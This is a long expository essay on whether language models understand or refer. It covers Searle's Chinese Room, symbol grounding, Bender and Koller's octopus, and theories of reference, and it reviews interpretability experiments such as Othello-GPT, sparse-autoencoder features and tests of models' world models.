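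The word "understand" is similarly ambiguous. According to Harnad, the argument depends completely on understanding being something that people are conscious of. If understanding can be unconscious, the man's failure to notice any proves little. The philosopher Larry Hauser accuses Searle of concluding too quickly that he understands nothing because he seems to himself to understand nothing. Harnad answers that someone who exchanged letters in Chinese for a lifetime, with no idea what any of them meant, could hardly count as understanding Chinese. He is probably right about the ordinary use of the word. But then the dispute is about whether running a program can produce consciousness, and the man can't find out by examining his own mind whether there is a second mind.

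The Chinese Room argument survives in a reduced form. Searle showed that something can carry out a program perfectly without understanding what the program is about, but not that running a program never produces any understanding.

### What fluent language models change

Language models affect the Chinese Room argument less than people expect, because Searle assumed from the start that the room could converse perfectly. But they have removed one objection to it. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper argued that nobody could learn anything from imagining a program able to pass the Turing test, because such a program was close to science fiction.

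Asking language models whether they understand doesn't help settle the question. In a 2024 conversation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT said that it understood English words. A few questions later, it agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People had been writing about Searle for over forty years by then, so a model trained on their text could produce either answer, whether or not it understood anything.

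*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, an essay in the online newsletter Nonzero, declares the argument dead. It argues that a language model's word vectors supply the semantics that Searle said computers lack. In its toy example, the axes represent deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Models that also process images can connect the word "apple" with a picture of an apple. By contrast, the essay says, Searle's rule book only turns some strings of symbols into others.

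But Searle let the programmers write any rules they liked, so the rules could include a table of positions. The man could look up both animals and subtract one position from the other to get (2, 7) without learning anything about snakes or tigers. Adding pictures repeats the robot reply, since the camera would only give him more numbers.

The essay does better when it defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand something. On that definition, we could say that a model understands without finding out whether it is conscious. This is a reasonable alternative to Searle's view, but it doesn't refute him, because he would reject the definition. The essay also wrongly says that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. He wrote there that a different chemistry from ours might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the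 rest of it".

The Language Log post that quotes McCarthy also raises other objections, which don't apply to Searle's argument. One is that Searle left out whoever translates between Chinese and English. Nobody translates in Searle's story, and the man can answer without translation because the rules mention only the shapes of the symbols. A commenter pointed out that the post relied on a summary that bears little relation to what Searle described.

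Choi (2026) makes a more ambitious attempt in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starting from the rule book. Choi observes that people outside the room could ask for the product of any two numbers. A book that listed every answer would be infinitely long, so a finite book has to contain a method. Even without arithmetic, listing replies to every possible 100-word conversation with a 10,000-word vocabulary would take 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

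Choi uses this to distinguish memorising from knowing. A system memorises if its description has to grow along with the number of answers it can give, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length gives more and more answers as the subject grows. A multiplication table up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and one up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million, but the multiplication method children learn at school stays the same length. For any subject where answers can be correct or incorrect, Choi defines meaning as a choice and ordering of operations that gives the correct answers, and concludes that syntax is sufficient for semantics in those subjects.

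Choi is right about the rule book, and the point helps anyone who pictures the man looking up ready-made replies, but Searle never relied on that picture. The man could multiply Chinese numerals correctly every time by a general method without knowing that they were numerals. Choi would say that the rule book knows multiplication. Searle could agree that the book contains a correct method and still deny that anything in the room knows what a number is. Choi's definition of meaning leaves out what Searle meant by the word, and Choi sets consciousness aside and leaves the origin of intentionality to another paper.

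Choi also assumes that somebody had to understand Chinese to write the book, and that its intelligence therefore came from its author. That fits Schank's programs but not a language model, whose weights nobody wrote. Its makers have to examine the model to learn what the weights stand for.

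## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to things

Searle held that a computer's symbols are about things only because people interpret them that way. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked what it would take for a machine's symbols to have meanings of their own. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese.

Harnad imagined an English speaker trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She looks up a word, finds other words she doesn't know, looks those up too, and never reaches one she understands. Harnad thought this was difficult. Codebreakers manage something like it with dead languages, but only because they already know another language and a good deal about the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn a first language from the dictionary alone, and that a program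 with nothing but symbols was in much the same position as someone trying to do so.

A few known words are enough to break the circle. Here is an invented dictionary with six entries:

- Horse: a grown foal. Foal: a young horse.
- Young: not grown. Grown: not young.
- Zebra: a striped horse. Striped: like a zebra.

A reader who knows none of the words in a six-word dictionary learns almost nothing from its definitions, but one who already knows "horse", "young" and "striped" can work out the other three. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must know to learn the rest from a real dictionary.

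Harnad thought that the first words had to get their meaning through the senses. A child who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can recognise her first zebra from the description "horse with stripes". He suggested that a neural network could learn which features of an image identify a horse and attach the name to them. Language models are neural networks too, but those trained only on text have no images to learn from.

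### The octopus

The best-known argument that text is not enough to learn meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. A speaker who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open a particular window, and understanding the sentence means working out that wish from the words. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the words cannot learn this relation, because the wish concerns a window, which is not a piece of language.

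In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but in time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for B's opinion, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. When a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave A's request for help to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

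The story is meant to support two claims. The first is that the octopus will eventually give itself away, because people keep talking about new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This claim has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A model can learn general patterns, so it doesn't need a stored reply for every message.

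The second claim is that the octopus's replies mean something only because A interprets them, even when they satisfy A. Good performance can't refute this claim, and Bender and Koller use that fact to defend their conclusion. They concede that accurate translation by a system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them, but add that it might just show that translation doesn't require understanding.

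Bender and Koller also argue that children don't learn language from words alone. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers learn a word more readily when they and the speaker are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show what a different kind of learner could learn from far more text.

### What a perfect source of clues could teach

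Text contains some clues about what it describes. Programmers write tests, such as a line stating that x equals 3 just after a line that sets x to 3. They want their tests to pass, so these statements are usually true, and a learner could use them to work out what the code does. English has a rough equivalent in sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", from which a reader can learn that the two descriptions refer to the same animal, but not which animal it is.

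Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied what an ideal learner could learn from clues about which expressions have the same value. Their learner can ask an infallible source whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is far more help than real text gives. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a code for each expression, such that comparing two codes shows whether the expressions have the same value in any given context where both can occur.

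The learner can always work out which expressions are equal if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Arithmetic without variables is an example. To find a code for "2+2", the learner checks all possible strings, shortest first, until it finds one that equals "2+2". The first match is "4". The same search for "1+3" also ends at "4", so the two expressions get the same code. This sorts the expressions correctly, but nothing in the procedure connects "4" with four things.

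Problems arise when an expression's value depends on its context, as a variable's does. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, a program checks whether a number n is less than M, a fixed number that the learner doesn't know and that may be infinite. The learner has to find out whether "n < M" always has the same value as "True". Suppose the largest n it has asked about is 1,000.

| Does "n < M" have the same value as "True"? | If M is infinite | If M is 1,001 |
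|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| n = 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| n = 1,001 | Yes | No |

The learner has received the same answers in both cases, so it must produce the same codes, and in one case they will be wrong. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M could always be larger still. So no learner can succeed on every language of this kind.

The proof is sound, but it is weak evidence against language models because, like Gold's theorem, it requires a learner to end up exactly right about every language in a class. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. If M is infinite, a person who could run the program on only one number at a time would never be certain of that either, whatever she could see or touch. The theorem is mostly about exact knowledge from finite evidence. Merrill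 and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limit there.

A later experiment suggests that context does make a practical difference. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language, in which an expression's meaning doesn't depend on context, could consistently evaluate and compare them. The models did much worse when meanings depended on context and the language was otherwise unchanged.

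### Names and their history

All this concerns what a system can learn about the link between words and things. But a word may refer to something even if the person using it couldn't say what that thing is. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have held that a great many words work this way.

The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word's reference depends largely on its history in a community. Somebody gives a thing a name, other people learn the name from them, and each new speaker uses it to refer to the same thing. Putnam added that ordinary speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

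Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this theory to language models. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, it would not be about anybody.

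On this view, Luke can refer to Peano because, unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself. He needs no experience of Peano and no true beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent its words from referring either. The word forms a model receives come from people who used them to refer, even if, as critics say, the model receives nothing else.

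Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things and written the same sentences about "water", but the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. A model trained on the writings of either planet would end up with the same weights, so it couldn't learn from text which liquid it was writing about. Bender and Koller are right about that, but the people who wrote the text couldn't have told the liquids apart either, and their words still referred to things.

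Whether language models belong to a community of speakers is harder to decide. Mandelkern and Linzen think the way models converse is evidence that they do, but do not claim to have proved it. They end by imagining Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language only from messages on a screen. When he types "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words are about the world outside. The example shows that a speaker can refer to things he has never encountered. But it is persuasive partly because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and people dispute whether a model has anything like his wishes or intentions.

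Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that a model can be a full member of the community of language users. On this account, using language involves taking on commitments. Anyone who makes a claim can be challenged, has to give reasons, and loses credibility if the claim turns out false. A model's output enters this practice, but only people judge claims and bear responsibility for them, so the output gets its meaning from the people who take it up. Fenoglio adds that no improvement in a model's behaviour could change this, though different institutions might. The account describes responsibility well but is less convincing about reference, because an anonymous note that says the bridge is out is about the bridge even if nobody can hold the writer responsible for it.

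*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if a model's words refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left traces in the relations between words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. A parrot that had picked up the name "Peano" would lack these relations, even though the name came from people who used it to refer.

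### What a representation is for

A second theory starts from the fact that anything with a meaning can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers explain how a state can be wrong in terms of what the state is for. Some cells in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they did so. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there. Learning can give a state a function too.

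Coelho Mollo and Millière use theories of this kind to answer what they call the vector grounding problem, which is Harnad's problem restated for systems that compute with lists of numbers. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links from words to sensory records, to other words and to databases. All of these links connect one representation with another, which doesn't explain how any representation comes to be about the world. They argue that this direct reference to the world is what matters, and they think a model needs two things to have it.

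One requirement for reference is information from the world. Text provides this indirectly, because things affect what people write about them. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others say, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model likewise receives information about uranium through what people write.

The other is a function that involves the world. Predicting the next word isn't enough, because a prediction is right or wrong only by comparison with a text. But companies also train chatbots on people's ratings, and usually tell the raters to prefer true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of saying what is true, so a false answer is a failure measured against the world. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt asking for accurate answers could give a model such a function during a conversation. Training on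 records of a game could too, because predicting the next move well requires respecting the rules.

Schüle takes the opposite view of the ratings, arguing that they mainly adjust a model's output and that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities with words before anyone trained models in this way. It would be odd if "coconut" in a model's output went from meaning nothing to referring to coconuts because raters had rewarded some true answers about history. Raters also see only text, and they may reward what sounds true. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may often be wrong and still have its function, as a nervous animal's alarm still has the function of signaling predators even if it is often false. That answers the worry about mistakes, but if raters consistently reward plausible answers, the model arguably acquires the function of sounding plausible.

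### What the speaker intends

According to a third theory, associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, meaning comes from communicative intentions. Someone who means something by an utterance intends to get an idea across to an audience, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning belongs to this tradition.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what language models produce has no meaning, because words have a meaning on a given occasion only if somebody produces them with the right intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

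Their main example is Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is a baseball bat, as everybody else can see. Most people would say her remark was false, so her intention decides what "bat" means, even though another reading would make the remark true. They extend the point to words in general. Whether "boot" means footwear or the back of a car depends on which variety of English the speaker is using, and any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages.

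The intentions don't have to be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even intentions of this kind. Software splits the text into pieces, which often aren't words, and gives each piece a number. The same design can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in it that could represent the numbers as standing for language.

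One of the replies they anticipate relies on a word's history. They answer it by quoting Kripke, who required a person picking up a name to intend to use it as others had. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had accepted that some such intention may be necessary, but thought it could be as slight and unspoken as a small child's. They left open whether a model could have an intention that slight.

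The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not require an intention. On their account, a name in a model's output can refer to whatever was the main cause of the information the model received under that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if most of the text concerned the boxer, the name would refer to him even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the view, but a better version would let the conversation help determine whom the name refers to, as it does when people use a name that many others share.

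Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the idea that a word's role is its meaning, arguing that even the meaning of "and" involves more than its role. The rule that "A and B" is true only when both parts are true has the same structure as an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on. Following the pattern for "and" is therefore not enough to connect a model's use of the word to truth.

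Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the output is still so useful because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If a chatbot produces the sentence "A bat is a mammal that can fly", readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. Strictly, they say, there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence concerns.

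This is very hard to believe of a sentence that calls the bat a flying mammal. Their account of how a model works is also partly wrong. They say that it represents "bat" by the same vector for both kinds of bat. That is true only of the first step, because attention then gives "bat" one vector near "cave" and another near "baseball". They locate Sita's intention in the concept that causes her to speak, so they would need to explain why an internal state that differs between the two bats and affects the next words could not play a similar role. They could still say that the state is not about bats, but their argument from ambiguity doesn't show this.

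### Libraries and photocopiers

A sentence can also mean something when the machine that prints it intends nothing. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, for example, is about pesticides. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether language models are more like libraries, which pass on what people have written, or like librarians, who have something to say themselves. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, Lederman and Mahowald don't count models as members of the community of speakers. They argue that models' words refer anyway, because training makes the output sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

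Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only if it preserves the meaning of the original, and that a model doesn't copy. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on its writings would acquire the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that training responds to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But the imaginary community understands its own sentences. The example changes what the text means while leaving it intelligible, so it doesn't test whether training responds to intelligibility. It closely resembles Twin Earth, where the same sentences also referred to different things because they had different histories.

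A new name is a harder case for the library comparison. If someone asks a chatbot to name a newly discovered beetle and the chatbot then uses the name it made up, there is no earlier use to pass on. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. The user could establish the reference by accepting the name, but if the name refers to the beetle before anyone accepts it, the model is behaving more like a librarian than a library.

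### Pictures, ratings and robots

Most of these arguments concern models trained on text alone, but the best-known chatbots have had other training too. Bender and Koller exempt such systems from their argument, saying that a learner could acquire some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of whether an exchange succeeded. A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out a coconut in a picture, whereas their octopus could not have picked one out from a row of objects. This ability is roughly what Harnad asked for.

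Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model on pictures as well as text is not enough to connect its words to things. Their example is CLIP, which learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They argue that this only ties one set of numbers to another. To support this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have an enormous amount of sensory information, but like a language model it would learn entirely from other people's contact with the world.

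They are right that a recording of a thing is not contact with it. But their theory requires a function with a standard of success outside language, and matching captions to photographs seems to be such a function. A caption that mentions a coconut is wrong if the photograph shows a melon. If human ratings of written answers can connect "coconut" with coconuts, it is strange to hold that photographs of coconuts can't.

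Acting on the world helps a system's words refer to things only if the system learns from the results. In a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, a program explored a virtual room, where looking at an unfamiliar object produced a message such as "This is a dax". It was then trained to obey instructions like "pick up a dax", with rewards for success. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its word "dax" refers to the objects in that virtual world. They contrast this with SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody adjusted the model according to whether the apple arrived, so attaching it to a robot didn't change what its words referred to.

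None of this would have persuaded Searle, who answered the robot reply by pointing out that cameras only give the man in the room more symbols. But he was asking whether the man understands the symbols, and a word can refer to something even if the person using it doesn't understand it.

### Referring and understanding

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. A misprinted encyclopedia may contain the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." That sentence is about Peano and is false, but the book hasn't made a claim about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that their argument doesn't show that models understand anything. Brain cells, for comparison, can represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

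If the man in the Chinese Room hands back the Chinese word for "hamburger", then on the historical theory the word can refer to hamburgers because of the Chinese speakers whose usage the programmers drew on, even though the man has no idea what he has written. Searle could accept this and call the reference derived. A defender of the model can answer that every speaker borrows most words from others, as Luke borrowed "Peano". But Luke understands that he is talking about a person, and the historical theory doesn't explain what that understanding consists of.

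*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore asks what the search for reference achieves if it provides no evidence of understanding. Finding out whether a chatbot's words refer does settle whether its mistakes are false statements or strings of marks that readers mistake for statements. The historical theory makes it more reasonable to call them false statements, at least for ordinary names and nouns, because it requires so little of people for their words to refer.

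Reference matters less on Chomsky's view, because he thinks people use words to refer to things and doubts that everyday words refer to anything by themselves. He would have to ask whether a model uses its words to refer, which can't be determined from how other people have used them. Harnad wrote that even if a machine could recognise, name and describe everything its symbols stood for, that would not guarantee that it had captured meaning as people experience it.

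## What is found inside language models and whether it amounts to understanding

A language model's answers are weak evidence of how it produces them, because a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut or by understanding the subject. But researchers can record every number a network computes while it processes a sentence. They can also change any of those numbers and run the network again, which nobody can do with a human brain. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

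### Reading a property off the activations

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but the vectors it computes, called activations, change with every sentence. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to read some property of the input from the activations.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They run it on thousands of sentences, save the activations from one layer, and label each sentence themselves. Then they train a probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network, and test it on new sentences. In a toy case with two activations per sentence, plural sentences might give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and singular ones (1, 3) and (2, 5). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for both plurals, and −2 and −3 for the singulars, so the probe only has to check the sign.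 A probe that only weights and adds the activations like this is called a linear probe.

A more powerful probe might compute the property itself, so careful researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network and compare the results.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used this method to look for the trees that linguists draw to show which words in a sentence belong together. In one common kind of tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is one link from "are", while "cabinet" is three links away, even though it is right next to "are" in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning searched for a single linear transformation of a network's word vectors that would make the distance between two words' vectors reflect the number of links between the words. They found one for BERT, a Google language model, and used it to rebuild the trees of new sentences. About 80%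 of the links were right, compared with about half for a method that links each word to its neighbour.

That is impressive for a network that had never processed a tree, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the trees for anything. A mechanic can learn a lot about an engine's condition from a car's odometer, but turning the odometer back doesn't repair the engine. Similarly, a probe may find information that has no effect on a network's output.

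### Changing the activations

A causal intervention tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers run the network on an input and record the output. They then run it again on the same input, but partway through they change the activations so that the probe reads, for example, "singular" instead of "plural". If the network now makes "is" more probable than "are", it was using the information. If its choice of verb stays the same, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use.

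This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but only if the researchers predict the particular change, because almost any large disturbance to the activations will alter the output somehow.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order, and no information about the board, colours or rules.

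Othello-GPT's first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memorized games don't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game that began with it was removed from the training data.

A player has to know the colour of each disc to find the legal moves, but the list of moves doesn't give the colours. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Probes with an extra layer were wrong about only 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

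The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's new choices with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the network's choices contained an average of 2.68 errors for the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, cutting the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards never appeared in training, so the network could hardly have been recalling similar games.

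*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. This makes sense, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a single vector at each layer could also switch a disc's owner in the network's representation. This cut the average number of errors in its legal-move predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10.

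But the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board. They suggest that it also uses a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

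In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3–6%. After training on only two million games, the two-move error rate was at least 26%.

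Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's, and found that the models' internal layouts were very similar. They present this as a counterexample to the claim, made by Harnad and by Bender and Koller, that a system that learns only from symbols can't connect them to things. The similarity is good evidence that the models found the same structure in the games, but matching one model to another doesn't connect either to a physical board.

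### Colours, directions and the Golden Gate Bridge

Othello is far simpler than the world ordinary language describes. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples pairing direction words with positions in a grid written out as text, then tested whether the models could place other direction words correctly. They did the same with colour names and numerical colour codes. The larger models often succeeded, which suggests that the relations between words like "left" and "right" in text already resemble the relations between the directions. Patel and Pavlick tested the models' answers, but Abdou and colleagues had examined BERT's activations in 2021 and found that those for colour words partly matched a standard three-dimensional map of colours.

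Researchers have found features inside a commercial model. Features are directions in the space of a layer's activations that correspond to a recognisable thing or property. A layer seems to hold many more features than there are numbers in its activation vector, because their directions can overlap slightly, so a single number usually means little by itself. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a very long learned list. They then name each direction based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

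In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked about it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude's answer to the same question included "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

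Beckmann and Queloz argue that such a feature does much of what a concept does for a person, because it unites many descriptions of one thing and affects what the model writes. The evidence that it unites descriptions is good. The experiment also shows that the feature can affect the output, but raising it to ten times its normal maximum is too large a disturbance to establish its everyday role. A better test would be to switch the feature off and see whether Claude could still answer ordinary questions about the bridge.

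Beckmann and Queloz also describe a change during training that some researchers call "grokking". For a long time the network seems only to memorise its training examples, and then it quickly becomes good at new ones. By some measures it also becomes simpler inside, as if a compact rule had replaced a long list.

Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features. The method may split one feature into several, produce features that fail on new text, or pick up statistical accidents, and people may misread what a feature responds to. They allow that even the theory of overlapping directions may be wrong. They also think that models combine these mechanisms with memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb, so one impressive feature does not guarantee that a model understands the rest of the subject.

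### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Several experiments have found networks that predict very well without a coherent model of what they are predicting. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain how this can happen using a simplified version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, though it keeps no record of the board.

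In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, then asked for new routes. Nearly every turn the transformers gave was possible. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map implied by a network's directions. For a network trained on random routes, the map had some streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers also tested whether a network allowed the same next turns after two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored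 0.50.

They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The kind of training data seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers applied the same tests to the original Othello networks, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. Random games and routes reach many odd positions, where shortcuts that rely on sensible play fail. People's writing is more like the championship games, so the tidy board found in the best-known Othello network may give too favorable a picture of language models.

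A year later, a team that included three of the same researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The best-fitting formula was different for each sample of solar systems, and the formulas made no sense, including one that left out the distance.

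Othello networks given a similar treatment often rebuilt the board with mistakes that didn't affect which moves were legal, so they had recovered as much of the board as their task required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets partly to the input. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit came out as a blurry cloud in the trained network's vectors for the bins.

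They switched to continuous coordinates, added noise to the training examples to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use many, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When it could use very few, its internal states came to represent Newton's forces.

This result is a good reply to anyone who thinks that transformers can't learn the law. It also fits the argument that every learner needs a preference among the hypotheses that fit its data, since none of the three changes includes anything about gravity. But the researchers already knew the law, and they shortened the history available to the network because applying Newton's law requires only the last two positions when the time between them is small. Someone studying a subject whose laws are unknown wouldn't know which preference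 to build in.

### A board that the network ignores

The clearest warning about probes comes from chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on between 500,000 and 16 million games. The networks trained on the most games chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests. Balogh and Jelasity then tested each network against a program that chose, from its legal moves, the one most likely to draw an illegal reply.

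None of the 24 networks was reliable. The program forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in only about 39% of games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chess position from the activations, and concluded that in most of the networks this representation had no causal role in the choice of moves. Even when one of their opponents tried to make the probe misread the position, the networks' illegal moves were usually illegal in the position the probe read, so the networks chose them although the activations contained the information needed to rule them out. For one network trained on ten million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal in the position the probe read.

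Balogh and Jelasity worked from each network's last layer, where the calculation is nearly finished, whereas the successful Othello edits began in the middle layers. A chess network might use its record of the board in earlier layers and still carry it, unused, in the last. Even so, an accurate probe isn't enough to show that a network relies on what the probe finds.

### What would change each side's mind

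All these results matter if meaning is a matter of role, as Piantadosi and Hill think. On this view, a state inside a model means "bridge" if it responds to bridges and has the right effects on what the model writes about roads, rivers and traffic. The edits to the Othello board count in favour of understanding, at least of Othello, and the map of Manhattan counts against it. If researchers switched off the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the model still answered questions about the bridge just as well, a supporter of this view would have to stop claiming that the feature is the model's concept of the bridge.

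The harder question is how coherent the roles have to be. Many people who can drive across a city would draw an inaccurate map of it, and we still say they understand what a street is. But they can usually find a way around a closed road, and the network trained on shortest routes could not. The theory doesn't specify exactly how much coherence is enough, so its supporters can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model understands.

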